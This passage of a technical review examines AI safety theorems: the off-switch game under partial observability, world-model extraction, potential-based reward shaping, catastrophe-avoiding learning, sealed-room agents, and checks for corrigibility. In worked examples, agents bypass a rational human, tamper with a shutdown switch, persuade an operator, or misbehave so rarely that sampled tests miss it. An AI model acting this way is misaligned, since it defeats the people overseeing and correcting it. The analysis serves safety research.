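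Other theorems do not carry over so easily. The belt has three states but infinitely many beliefs, because each further lit reading produces a new one, so a proof that relies on a finite number of states no longer works. Some theorems require that the agent can get from any state to any other. This may fail for beliefs even if it holds for states, because an agent that learns the state may never again be as unsure as it was at the start. Theorems about "most reward functions" are also difficult to carry over. The reward for a belief is always a weighted average of the rewards for the states, and almost no functions of the belief have this form, so a result that holds for most functions of the belief could fail for every function that comes from rewards on states.

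The reduction also assumes that the agent can calculate its belief correctly. A trained system only approximates that belief, and if it mistakes one hidden state for another, the error is better treated as a failure of the Markov property.

Finally, the reduction applies only when there is one decision-maker. If an AI and a human receive different signals, they have different histories, and no single belief represents both. The off-switch game has this problem when both players have private information, so one has to analyse it directly.

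### A rational human whom the AI bypasses

Garber and colleagues tested full observability in their Partially Observable Off-Switch Game. Chance picks a state, and the human and the AI each receive an observation that depends on it. They then have the same moves as in the original game and still share one payoff. The researchers look for an optimal policy pair, meaning one rule for the AI and one for the human that together give the highest average payoff. The game is more general than the original only in what the players see and what the payoff may be when the AI is off. The human is still rational, getting her answer still doesn't lower the payoff, and there is still only one round, although *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* calls the game the most general variant of the off-switch game.

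In their main example, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI obtains some code for the job. It is either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

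| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes an old computer, whereas legacy code on a new computer merely fails to delete the files.

If the AI always waits, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, letting the AI act is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, letting it act is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she allows it. The average payoff over all four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

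Now suppose the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits when the code is modern. The human makes the same choices as before. Legacy code runs on both versions and modern code runs only on version 2.0, so the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal policy pair. The AI therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time, and in half of those cases it runs code she would have stopped if she had known what it was.

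This happens because the human's answer about legacy code is wrong whichever version she has. On version 1.0 she stops code worth 3, and on version 2.0 she allows code worth −1. She reasons correctly from incomplete information. The AI knows that the code is legacy, so it values waiting at −1/2 and running the code at 1.

The result holds even if the human does not work out that the AI asks only about modern code. Such a human would make the same choices, and the AI's best response would still be to run legacy code without asking. Garber and colleagues also analyse such humans in general, partly because experiments on games suggest that people who cannot coordinate beforehand reason only one or two steps about each other.

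### The condition behind the original theorem

The example violates both full observability and a weaker condition, that the AI's observations are redundant. Garber and colleagues call the AI's observations redundant if they give no further information about the state to someone who already has the human's observations. Their Proposition 4.3 states that if the AI's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI always waits, even if the human does not see the whole state. Conversely, if the human's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the AI never waits.

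They prove this by comparing the game with one where the AI sees exactly what the human sees, but a small repair to the original five-line proof gives the same result. Let V be the human's estimate of U, the average of U given what she has observed. She allows the action if V is at least 0. If the AI's observations are redundant, it has no grounds to correct her estimate, so it can use V in place of U throughout. Waiting is then worth the average of max(V, 0), and the last line of the proof still applies.

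With legacy code, the AI does have reason to correct her. She estimates the code is worth −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, which would make waiting worth (0 + 2)/2 = 1. But the AI knows that the code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, so it values waiting at (0 − 1)/2 = −1/2.

Changing who sees what, while keeping the same payoffs, separates the two conditions:

| Human sees | AI sees | Payoff if the AI always waits | Best possible payoff |
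|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Version | Code type | 1 | 7/4 |
| Version and code type | Code type | 2 | 2 |
| Version | Version and code type | 1 | 2 |

When the AI sees nothing, neither player knows the code type, so neither has full observability. Always waiting is still optimal because the AI knows nothing the human doesn't. The conclusion depends only on the AI's observations being redundant, which the human's full knowledge guaranteed in the original game.

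This repair makes the theorem more accurate but not much more useful for claims about advanced AI. People use AI systems largely because the systems can read and check more than a person can, so their observations will seldom be redundant. Garber and colleagues similarly say that the shutdown problem is most worrying for AI systems that may have vast amounts of private information.

### More information can mean less waiting

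If the AI's private information causes the problem, informing the human better or letting the AI see less solves it, provided the AI has no private information left. A human who sees both the version and the code type can make every decision herself. She can also do so if the AI can report everything it has observed. If the AI keeps some private information, these changes can make the problem worse.

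Proposition 4.9 states that better information for the human can make the AI wait less. In the example that proves it, there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the AI always waits, she stops the code on 1.0 and 1.1 and allows it on 2.0. Waiting is then worth a total of 3 over the three versions for each of code A and code B. Running code A without asking is worth 1 − 2 + 3 = 2, so the AI does better by waiting.

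If the human can now see the whole version number, she still stops the code on 1.0 but allows it on 1.1, where it is worth (−2 + 3)/2 on average. Her answers about code B improve, and waiting for them is now worth 6. Her answers about code A get worse because she now allows it on 1.1, and waiting for them is worth only 1. Running code A without asking is still worth 2, so the AI stops asking about it. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, and the AI waits half as often.

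By Proposition 4.11, the AI can also wait less when it knows less. For example, suppose an AI offers to fix a programmer's bugs. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs. The AI's help is worth 2, 3 or 4 respectively to a novice, and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. If the AI can distinguish all three cases, it acts without waiting for approval only when there are many bugs, since both kinds of programmer then want its help. If it cannot tell "some" from "many", it acts without waiting in both cases, accepting a loss of 1 for experts with some bugs to gain 2 for experts with many. It then waits in a third of cases instead of two thirds, and the average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

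Garber and colleagues explain both results in the same way. What the players can see determines the sets of states in which they can make the action happen. An optimal pair picks the best available set, and a change in information can add or remove sets. Reaching the new best set may require the AI to wait more or less, since the payoff does not reward waiting itself.

A limited message from the AI to the human can have the same effect. In an example with three possible observations, the AI always waits if it cannot communicate, waits only rarely if it can choose between two messages, and again always waits if it has three. With the printed payoffs, the two-message case is a tie, because the AI can also reach the best payoff of 39/4 by always waiting and using one message for two of its observations. Raising one of the payoffs slightly breaks the tie in favour of acting, so the proposition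 still holds.

The choice of conclusion matters here too. Garber and colleagues prove that, in optimal play, better information never lowers the average payoff. So although the AI in this game no longer always lets the human decide, it still does as well for her as their joint information and communication allow. Garber and colleagues think a bypass that raises her payoff can still be a problem, because the payoff function may not capture everything she cares about, and an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise it may then do harm. Their counterexamples show that the original theorem needs some condition on the AI's private information, but leave open how often real systems would bypass their supervisors without it.

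### The world-model theorem

Full observability plays a different role in *General agents contain world models*, where Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. They see this as useful for safety because several proposals for checking an agent's plans require an accurate model of its environment, and the theorem provides a way to extract one from the agent.

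The environment is an MDP without rewards or a discount factor. It has finitely many states, its transition probabilities stay the same over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. A sub-goal might be to reach some state eventually or on the next step. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent sees the whole state and is deterministic, so it always takes the same action given the same history and goal. It has a failure rate of at most δ, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

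Let P be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The theorem states that the agent's policy alone determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot's attempt to grip a box succeeds with probability 0.35. The robot is told either to press a left button and then succeed at most k times in its next 20 attempts, or to press a right button and then succeed more than k times. The button it presses shows which outcome it treats as more likely. At k = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 42 per cent and the chance of more is 58 per cent, so a perfect agent presses the right button. At k = 7, the chances are 60 and 40 per cent, so it presses the left one. The switch at 7 gives the estimate 7/20 = 0.35. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but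 only where the two chances are fairly close, which limits the error.

Deeper goals give a more precise estimate. Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for returning to the box and gripping it and one for the outcome, and the button adds one more to the whole goal. Twenty attempts therefore make a goal of depth 41, where the error bound for a perfect agent is 0.107. With 2,000 attempts, the depth is 4,001 and the bound falls to 0.011. At that depth, the bound is still only 0.034 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9. An agent that pursues very long goals must therefore have an accurate model even if it fails at most of them.

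At depth 1, by contrast, the bound is useless. Richens and colleagues prove separately that nothing about P can be inferred from an agent that is optimal only for the immediate results of its next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired result, but not the probabilities themselves. Recovering P therefore depends on goal depth. It depends less on the agent being competent at every goal. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, yet the average error of the recovered model fell with goal depth at about the rate in the theorem.

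### Hiding the state from the agent

Richens and colleagues list full observability as a limitation of their proof and say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about the hidden variables in a partially observed environment. The belief-state reduction does not settle this. Their proof requires finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and beliefs may satisfy neither condition. Even if the proof worked for beliefs, the extracted model would describe how the agent's beliefs change, which depends on its sensors as well as on the world.

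*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) deals with the hidden states directly. It first drops the assumption that the agent is deterministic, because randomness can help an agent that cannot see which state it is in. If two states look the same but require different actions, an agent that always responds to the same observation in the same way can get stuck, while one that acts at random will eventually get through.

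An agent that acts at random reveals its preference through how often it presses each button, and this makes the estimate less precise. The failure rate must now be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the buttons could have a failure rate of one half without knowing anything about P, because it would pick the better goal half the time. With N attempts, the new bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L/N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N,

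where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)). For the gripping robot with δ = 0.2, the bound after 20 attempts is 0.23, compared with 0.12 for a deterministic agent. After 2,000 attempts, the two bounds are 0.016 and 0.012.

Hiding the states then makes the bound no worse. In the original proof, the agent has to return to the box repeatedly, and it uses the current state to find its way. Cifuentes observes that it could also act at random. In a finite environment where every state is reachable from every other, a random agent will eventually be in front of the box and try to grip it. The grip then succeeds with probability P, as it would for an agent that observes the states. The goals set no deadline, so the delay doesn't reduce the chance of success. The best possible chance of achieving each goal is therefore the same whether or not the agent observes the states, and only the choice of button requires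 any knowledge.

One can still recover the probability of every transition between the underlying states, including states that the agent cannot tell apart. The only loss in the conclusion is some precision, due to the randomness. However, one premise is now much stronger, because the agent must still be good at goals about the underlying states even though it may be unable to see them. A robot without any sensors would have to choose correctly between "at most seven successes" and "more than seven" without ever finding out whether any attempt had succeeded. Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive for this reason and notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it.

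If the goals refer to what the agent observes, the conclusion can fail. Cifuentes gives the extreme case, where every state looks the same. The optimal policies for goals about observations then do not depend on P, so nobody can infer P from them. The conclusion can also fail when the sensors carry some information. Suppose the robot gets one reading after each attempt, and the box then drops back into place. If the reading is correct with probability 0.9 and P is 0.35, the reading is "gripped" with probability 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.38. If the reading is correct with probability 0.8 and P is 0.30, the probability is still 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.38. An agent that is perfect at every goal about its readings would behave identically in the two worlds, so its behaviour cannot reveal P. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions one can recover from such goals in general.

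The extension also assumes no time pressure. Cifuentes warns that it might be false if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, since an agent that sees its surroundings will usually get back to the box sooner than one that wanders. Permanent mistakes would cause a similar problem, since a blind robot near a staircase should not move at random, but the theorem excludes this case by requiring a route back from every state.

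Other researchers have adapted the conclusion to partial observability. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that an agent that performs well on average in partially observable tasks must have a belief-like memory that keeps the distinctions it needs for prediction. When the agent sees the whole state, the same method approximately recovers the transition probabilities. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also shifts the focus to memory and examines what an agent must store if it sees only its own trajectory. These results are closer to what most people would expect of an agent with limited sensors, but they do not guarantee that someone could recover the underlying dynamics from its behaviour.

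### Warning signs in the two proofs

The off-switch theorem depends on full observability, but the world-model theorem does not, at least while the goals refer to underlying states. A reviewer could have suspected this from where each proof uses the assumption. In the off-switch proof, what the human knows determines whether she allows the action, and her decision determines the value of waiting, which the conclusion compares with the value of acting. In the file-deletion game, waiting is worth 2 if she sees everything and 1 if she sees only the version, so a reviewer would expect the comparison to change.

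The world-model proof uses the agent's view of the state only to establish that the agent can return to the box with probability 1. The later steps do not depend on how it gets there or how long it takes. A reviewer therefore has reason to look for a way to return that requires less information, and random movement is about the simplest candidate. An assumption is more likely to be unnecessary when the proof uses it only to establish an intermediate fact that could be proved another way.

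Tracing the proof in this way would not have revealed the problem with the goals, because the definition of a capable agent has the same wording in both versions of the theorem and no line of the proof fails. But the definition was natural only because the agent could see the states that its goals mention. After relaxing an assumption, a reviewer should therefore check whether the remaining definitions still describe the systems in the target claim. For the world-model theorem, that depends on who judges success. If a developer trains a robot in a simulator and can score it by whether it really gripped the box, goals about the underlying states make sense even if the robot cannot tell whether it succeeded. But if the only evidence of the robot's competence is that its own readings come out as requested, the premise of the extended theorem is unsupported.

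## Testing finite horizons and episodes

The horizon often appears in a proof as a single symbol, such as the upper limit of a sum, so readers can overlook how much depends on it. In the world-model theorem, for example, goal depth acts as a horizon, and the conclusion no longer holds at depth 1.

The episode assumption is easier to test as two separate assumptions. The first is that rewards after the last step do not count. The second is that the reset restores the starting situation, so nothing the agent does in one episode affects the next. Some proofs need only one of these.

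A reviewer can lengthen the horizon, remove the reset, or make the end uncertain. After each change, the reviewer redoes the derivation and looks for the term that changes.

The conveyor belt shows why more than one change is worth trying. With a request pending and γ = 0.9, the agent in a ten-step run stops the belt only at the tenth step, when it has no later reward to lose. Lengthening the run to a million steps only moves the stop to the millionth step, so "never stops" is false at every finite horizon. A reset has a similar effect, even if the agent values later runs. If someone restarts the belt after every ten steps, with a new request pending, the agent stops it at every tenth step, because the belt is about to restart anyway and stopping loses no later reward.

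But if the run has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each step, the agent never knows that a step is the last. Carrying on is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 9.2, so the agent never stops the belt. A random end works like extra discounting, and the result holds as long as the chance of ending is below about 26 per cent per step. The theorem can therefore apply to a run that ends, but only if the agent cannot foresee the last step and the run is unlikely to end soon.

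### A leftover term in reward shaping

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. If the reward comes only at the end of a long task, learning is slow, so developers often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. These added rewards can change what the agent learns to do. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains that if an agent gets a bonus for entering some area and no penalty for leaving it, it can gain reward by leaving and re-entering repeatedly. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of an agent that rode in circles while learning to ride a bicycle.

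Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping that avoids this. The developer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the agent moves from s to s′. The theorem is that this leaves the optimal policies of a discounted MDP unchanged.

The theorem matters for alignment because some researchers try to infer a reward function from human behaviour. If two reward functions differ only by this kind of shaping, they have the same optimal policies, so nobody needs to tell them apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), which builds on the theorem, states that such shaping "always" preserves the optimal policies.

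To see where the horizon comes in, add up the shaping rewards over three steps:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the states in between cancel. Over N steps, the sum is

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The starting potential, Φ(s₀), is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot affect which policy is best. The other term can, because it depends on the final state, s_N, which the agent's actions help to determine. This term remains if the process stops after N steps. With an infinite horizon, it vanishes provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

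Suppose γ = 0.9 and the starting state has potential 0. Option A gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state with potential 0. Option B gives no reward and leads to a state with potential 2. Without shaping, A is better. Shaping leaves A's value at 1 but raises B's to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so B is better if the episode stops there.

Now suppose the process continues forever in whichever state the agent has reached, with no further ordinary reward. After A, there is no further shaping reward either. After B, each further step brings a shaping reward of 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, and these add up to −0.2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −1.8. This cancels the earlier 1.8, so B is worth 0 and A is the better choice.

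At γ = 0.9, B is worth 2 × 0.9^N after N steps. This is 1.06 at six steps and 0.96 at seven, so A wins from seven steps on. If the episode ends at random instead, A wins as long as the chance of ending after each step is below one ninth. At γ = 0.99, A wins only from 69 steps on. At γ = 1, A never wins, because staying in the same state has a shaping reward of 0 and nothing cancels B's bonus. A horizon that is long enough for one value of γ may therefore be too short for another.

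In Grześ's example, one goal has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. If the episode ends at either goal, shaping makes the agent prefer the goal with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. With several agents, shaping can also create a new Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. Grześ shows that in a two-step game with outcomes of 10, 9 and −10, a large enough potential on the worst outcome makes it an equilibrium if the game ends there.

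The repair is to set the potential to zero in any state where an episode stops, even if a time limit cut it off. In the example above, this makes B worth 0. Omitting the shaping reward for the last move, as Grześ had proposed earlier, isn't enough, because the sum then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state, which the agent can also influence. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the repair as making the potential depend on time, since the same state keeps its usual potential if the run continues.

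Giving every final state the same potential also works if γ = 1. With discounting, it works only if all episodes have the same length, because otherwise the agent has a reason to finish early or late. For example, with γ = 0.9, a final potential of 2 is worth 1.8 after one step but only 1.18 after five.

Some developers have reasons not to set the final potential to zero. If reward comes only from reaching a goal, doing so gives the same total to every run from the same start that fails to reach the goal, however close it came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps the final potentials for a stronger effect on learning speed, and accepts that the optimal policy may change. That is a reasonable choice, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

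Ng and colleagues' theorem remains true, but its assumption of an infinite horizon matters to someone who trains agents in episodes. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that learning algorithms must in practice cut the horizon somewhere, so the leftover term is hard to avoid. A developer who has learned a reward function only up to shaping and then trains a system on it in short episodes may get an agent that chooses B.

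### Resets and fatal mistakes

Many theorems about learning agents put an upper bound on regret, the difference between what a good policy would have earned and what the agent earns while it learns. A typical result is that the average regret per step approaches zero as the run gets longer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that most algorithms with such guarantees essentially try every behaviour to see what works. This is safe only if no mistake is permanent. Theorists therefore assume either that every action is reversible or that the environment resets after each episode.

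Suppose an agent has 1,000 episodes of 10 steps and can earn a reward of at most 1 per step, or 10,000 in all. A fatal mistake loses it at most 10, because the reset revives the agent for the next episode. An agent that makes fatal mistakes in 20 episodes therefore loses at most 200, or 2 per cent of the total. With 100,000 episodes, the same mistakes lose it at most 0.02 per cent, so the average regret shrinks towards zero.

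In a 10,000-step run without resets, an agent that makes a fatal mistake at the tenth step loses the reward from at least 9,990 steps. A longer run doesn't help, because the agent loses the extra reward as well. Removing resets increases the most that one mistake can lose from the reward in one episode to the reward in the rest of the run. The agent can then no longer try an action just to find out whether it is fatal without risking all its remaining reward.

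The assumption that the environment resets can be true during training, because a simulator can be reset. But Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will meet unfamiliar situations after deployment, where nobody can undo their mistakes.

Their own theorems use different assumptions. In each round, the agent sees a situation x and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round if the agent takes action y. The agent never observes this payoff. Its overall result is the product of the payoffs, which is the chance of getting through all the rounds. An agent with a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe in each of 1,000 rounds has an average payoff of 0.999 but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all.

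The agent also needs to be able to transfer what it learns. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations and L is a constant. In other words, what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe here.

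These assumptions alone are not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks for help in a shrinking fraction of rounds may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would avoid. Their proof divides possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in any other. With 10,000 sections, a maximum risk of 1 in 20,000, and at most 1,000 requests for help in a million rounds, the agent has to guess in at least nine tenths of the sections. Its chance of surviving is roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor always survives.

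For a positive result, the mentor's policy must also belong to a known class of policies that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues then give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking for help both fall to zero as the run gets longer. It follows the policies that have agreed best with the mentor, and asks for help when it is considering an action that the mentor has not taken in a similar enough situation. Learning limits the number of mistakes, and local generalization limits the harm from each. Local generalization therefore replaces the resets that older proofs relied on, and a reviewer should examine it just as closely. Plaut and colleagues show that without it the problem can again be impossible, because a single mistake may be fatal.

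This guarantee requires a long horizon, and how long depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. If we ignore constants and logarithms, with one number the bounds after a million rounds are 10 per cent on the rate of asking and 0.01 on regret. With ten numbers, they are 72 per cent and 0.52. In that case, we may be able to infer little about a run of realistic length from a theorem about the limit.

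The definition of regret also leaves out one kind of permanent effect, because it compares the agent with the mentor in the situations the agent actually meets. Suppose an AI driver takes an icy mountain road that the mentor would have avoided, then drives on it exactly as the mentor would. Its regret on that road is zero. Plaut and colleagues left open the more general question of whether an agent with a single run and irreversible actions can keep both its regret and its questions to a shrinking fraction of the rounds while also earning high reward.

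### An episode that is part of the design

Some theorems have conclusions that depend on the horizon by design. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room. A human operator in the room reads its output and gives it rewards, and opening the door ends the episode. The agent maximises only the reward of the current episode. It can affect the outside world only after the door opens, which is too late to affect that reward, so it has no motive to gain influence there.

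Suppose the agent could persuade the operator to do it a favour after the operator leaves the room. The persuasion would reduce its reward by 2 units in this episode, and the favour would add 5 in the next. An agent that counts only the current episode would lose 2 and gain nothing, so it doesn't try. If it gave the next episode's reward a weight w, it would gain 5w − 2, which is positive once w exceeds 0.4. The result depends equally on the room being sealed. If the operator had a telephone and might arrange the favour before the episode ended, even an agent that ignored later episodes would try once the chance of success exceeded 0.4.

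The conclusion clearly depends on the finite episode, which is a requirement for whoever builds the system rather than a guess about how the world works. An infinite horizon is therefore not a reasonable alternative, and if the conclusion fails under one, that shows only that the designers were right to include the finite episode. It is more useful to check whether a system that someone has built satisfies the assumption, which takes inspection and experiment more than mathematics.

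The episode must end by the time information can first leave the room, and nothing the agent does may open another way out. One should also check what determines the episode's length. If each step earned a reward of 1 and the agent could persuade the operator to stay five steps longer by giving up 2 in reward, it would gain 3. The finite episode would remove the agent's motive to influence the world outside the room but leave a motive to influence the operator inside it. Fixing the length in advance avoids this incentive to prolong the episode.

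The agent's objective is harder to check. In the mathematical model, the designers write it down, but developers who train a neural network choose only how to score it, and the network may learn a different objective. Even if they score it one episode at a time, it may learn to favour results that come after the episode, especially if its actions in one episode affect the data it trains on in the next.

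The agent's beliefs matter too, as they did in the off-switch game. An agent that wrongly believes outside events can change its current reward has a motive to influence them, however well the room is sealed. Cohen and colleagues address this by giving lower initial probability to world models that need more memory, and by assuming that the mistaken models need more than the correct one. That assumption concerns how much memory models need to fit the data, so builders can't make it true by sealing the room. The guarantee is also asymptotic, so it applies to the agent's behavior after it has learned enough.

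The argument requires only that the agent not care about what happens after the episode, whereas the learning theorems require a reset that restores the world. The operator still leaves the room with whatever the agent has written, and following mistaken advice could do permanent harm even if the agent didn't intend it.

### Checking an agent for a limited time

Whether a question has a computable answer can also depend on whether the horizon is finite. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi asked whether it is possible to check that an agent will stay corrigible, meaning that it will let people correct it and shut it down. The agent might be any program, such as one an attacker has altered.

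According to Proposition 4, no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever finishes, which no program can solve in all cases. For any program P, one can build an agent that runs P, does nothing in the meantime, and violates corrigibility if P finishes. A program that could always decide whether such an agent will violate corrigibility could also solve the halting problem. According to Proposition 5, the question becomes decidable if it is limited to the first H steps.

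The question remains decidable however long the finite horizon is, but a favourable answer covers only the steps checked. An agent that first misbehaves at step H + 1 passes a check of H steps. Someone who cites Proposition 5 for the claim that "we can verify that this system is safe" therefore has to state how many steps the check covers.

H also has to count steps of computation. If it counted only the agent's actions, and the agent could compute without limit before each one, the agent could run P before its first action, and the question would be undecidable even for H = 1. Nayebi's definition counts interactions with the environment, but the proof assumes that simulating a run takes at most H steps of the simulator.

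The undecidability result requires unlimited memory as well as unlimited time. Suppose the agent and its environment together have 1,000 possible states and move between them with fixed probabilities. If they can reach a bad state, they can do so within 999 steps, because the shortest route never visits a state twice. Checking 999 steps therefore shows whether they can ever reach one. Every real computer has finite memory, so this method always works in principle, but it soon becomes infeasible because even 300 bits of memory allow more than 10^90 states.

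Proposition 5 also includes the claim that a randomised test can check the first H steps quickly, but the proof does not support it. Nayebi defines an agent as safe if its chance of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. The test simulates the agent many times and reports "safe" if the estimated rate of violations is below one quarter. So an unsafe agent that misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs will nearly always pass.

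A stricter threshold would not solve this. An agent might toss 30 coins and misbehave only if they match a hidden pattern. Its chance of a violation is about one in a billion, so a few thousand simulations will almost certainly miss it. If the agent instead misbehaves whenever the tosses satisfy a given logical formula, then deciding whether it is safe means deciding whether the formula has a solution, and most computer scientists doubt that any fast method can do this in general. The question is still decidable, because a checker could try every sequence of tosses, but 100 tosses have about 10^30 sequences.

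Sampling can still support a weaker claim. If 3,000 independent runs show no violation, one can be 95 per cent confident that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000 for runs of that length. This would be valuable evidence for many uses, but it doesn't show that the probability of a violation is zero, as the definition of safety requires.

The horizon also limits Nayebi's guarantee for agents that follow the corrigible design over several rounds. With no errors in the agent's learned objective or its planning, the probability of failure is zero for any number of rounds T. With errors, the bound on that probability is proportional to

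1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1).

At γ = 0.3, this sum is 1 for one round, about 176 for five and about 73,000 for ten. If the bound for one round is one in a million, it reaches 7 per cent at ten rounds and exceeds 1 at thirteen, which makes it uninformative. The true probability of failure may be much lower. The bound grows because the proof assumes only that the agent's total discounted reward is close to the best possible. A violation in round ten has less than a ten-thousandth of the weight of one in the first round, so the agent could often commit a violation in round ten and still come close to the best total.

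## Testing discounting

Nayebi's bound depends on both the horizon and the discount factor, γ. In a model, γ can have any of three meanings, and the formula is the same for all of them, so a reviewer has to determine which one the target claim depends on.

### Three readings of γ

γ may be only a device that keeps infinite sums finite, as it does for the conveyor belt agent that carries on forever. Only on this reading is γ purely a tractability assumption. Any other way of comparing endless streams of reward should then do as well, such as the average reward per step.

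γ may also stand for a fixed chance that the process ends, since a random end works like discounting. At γ = 0.99, that chance is 1 per cent per step, and a run lasts 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps on average. This is a claim about the world, and one can check it against how long such systems actually run. It also implies that the agent cannot change the chance of ending, which is an awkward assumption in a theorem about shutdown. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance after each step that someone switches the belt agent off for good. Carrying on is then worth 10. If the agent could tamper with the switch and reduce the chance to 1 per cent, carrying on would be worth 100, so it would give up as much as 90 in reward to do this. A model with a fixed γ leaves that option out.

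Finally, γ may describe the agent's impatience, or how much less it values a reward that comes later. This is a claim about the agent's objective, and judging it requires knowing how long a step is. At γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after 69 steps. That is about a minute for an agent that acts every second, and more than two months for one that acts once a day.

A theorem with γ = 0.9 applies equally to an impatient agent and to one that has a 10 per cent chance of stopping at each step, but the difference often matters to the target claim. For example, if the owner of the belt promises never to switch it off, that changes the chance of stopping but not the agent's impatience.

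### Varying γ from 0 to 1

To test the assumption, a reviewer redoes the derivation with γ as a variable and checks how the conclusion changes as γ goes from 0 toward 1. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward. Near γ = 1 the totals become very large, so multiplying them by 1 − γ helps by converting them to rewards per step.

The reviewer should also note whether the conclusion changes suddenly or gradually as γ changes. With a request pending, the belt agent's best action switches from stopping to carrying on at γ = 2/3, so a reader needs to know which side of 2/3 a real system's γ is on. If the reward for stopping is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, the agent carries on in 10 per cent of cases at γ = 0.5, 50 per cent at γ = 0.9 and all cases from γ = 0.95. Conclusions about "most" reward functions usually change gradually like this, so the reader needs to know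 how large the majority is.

At the upper limit, "γ = 1" can mean different things. Suppose two policies earn 1 per step forever, except that one earns nothing in its first step. The policy without the loss has the higher discounted return for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. But both policies have the same average reward, because one lost step doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps. A theorem about average reward may therefore fail for every γ below 1, however close.

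### The permutation argument

This difference affects the best-known theorems about shutdown. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what behaviour is optimal for most reward functions in a given MDP. The reward functions they considered depend on the current state, not on the history.

Suppose a robot can either shut down permanently or enter a workshop. It can remain in the workshop, or go on to a storeroom or a yard and remain there. Shutdown has a reward of 9 per step, the workshop 5, the storeroom 4 and the yard 2, so shutting down is optimal. If the rewards of shutdown and the workshop are swapped, remaining in the workshop earns 9 and shutting down earns 5, so staying on is optimal. The same swap turns each reward function that favours shutdown into a different one that favours staying on, so at least as many reward functions favour staying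 on as favour shutdown, for any discount factor γ.

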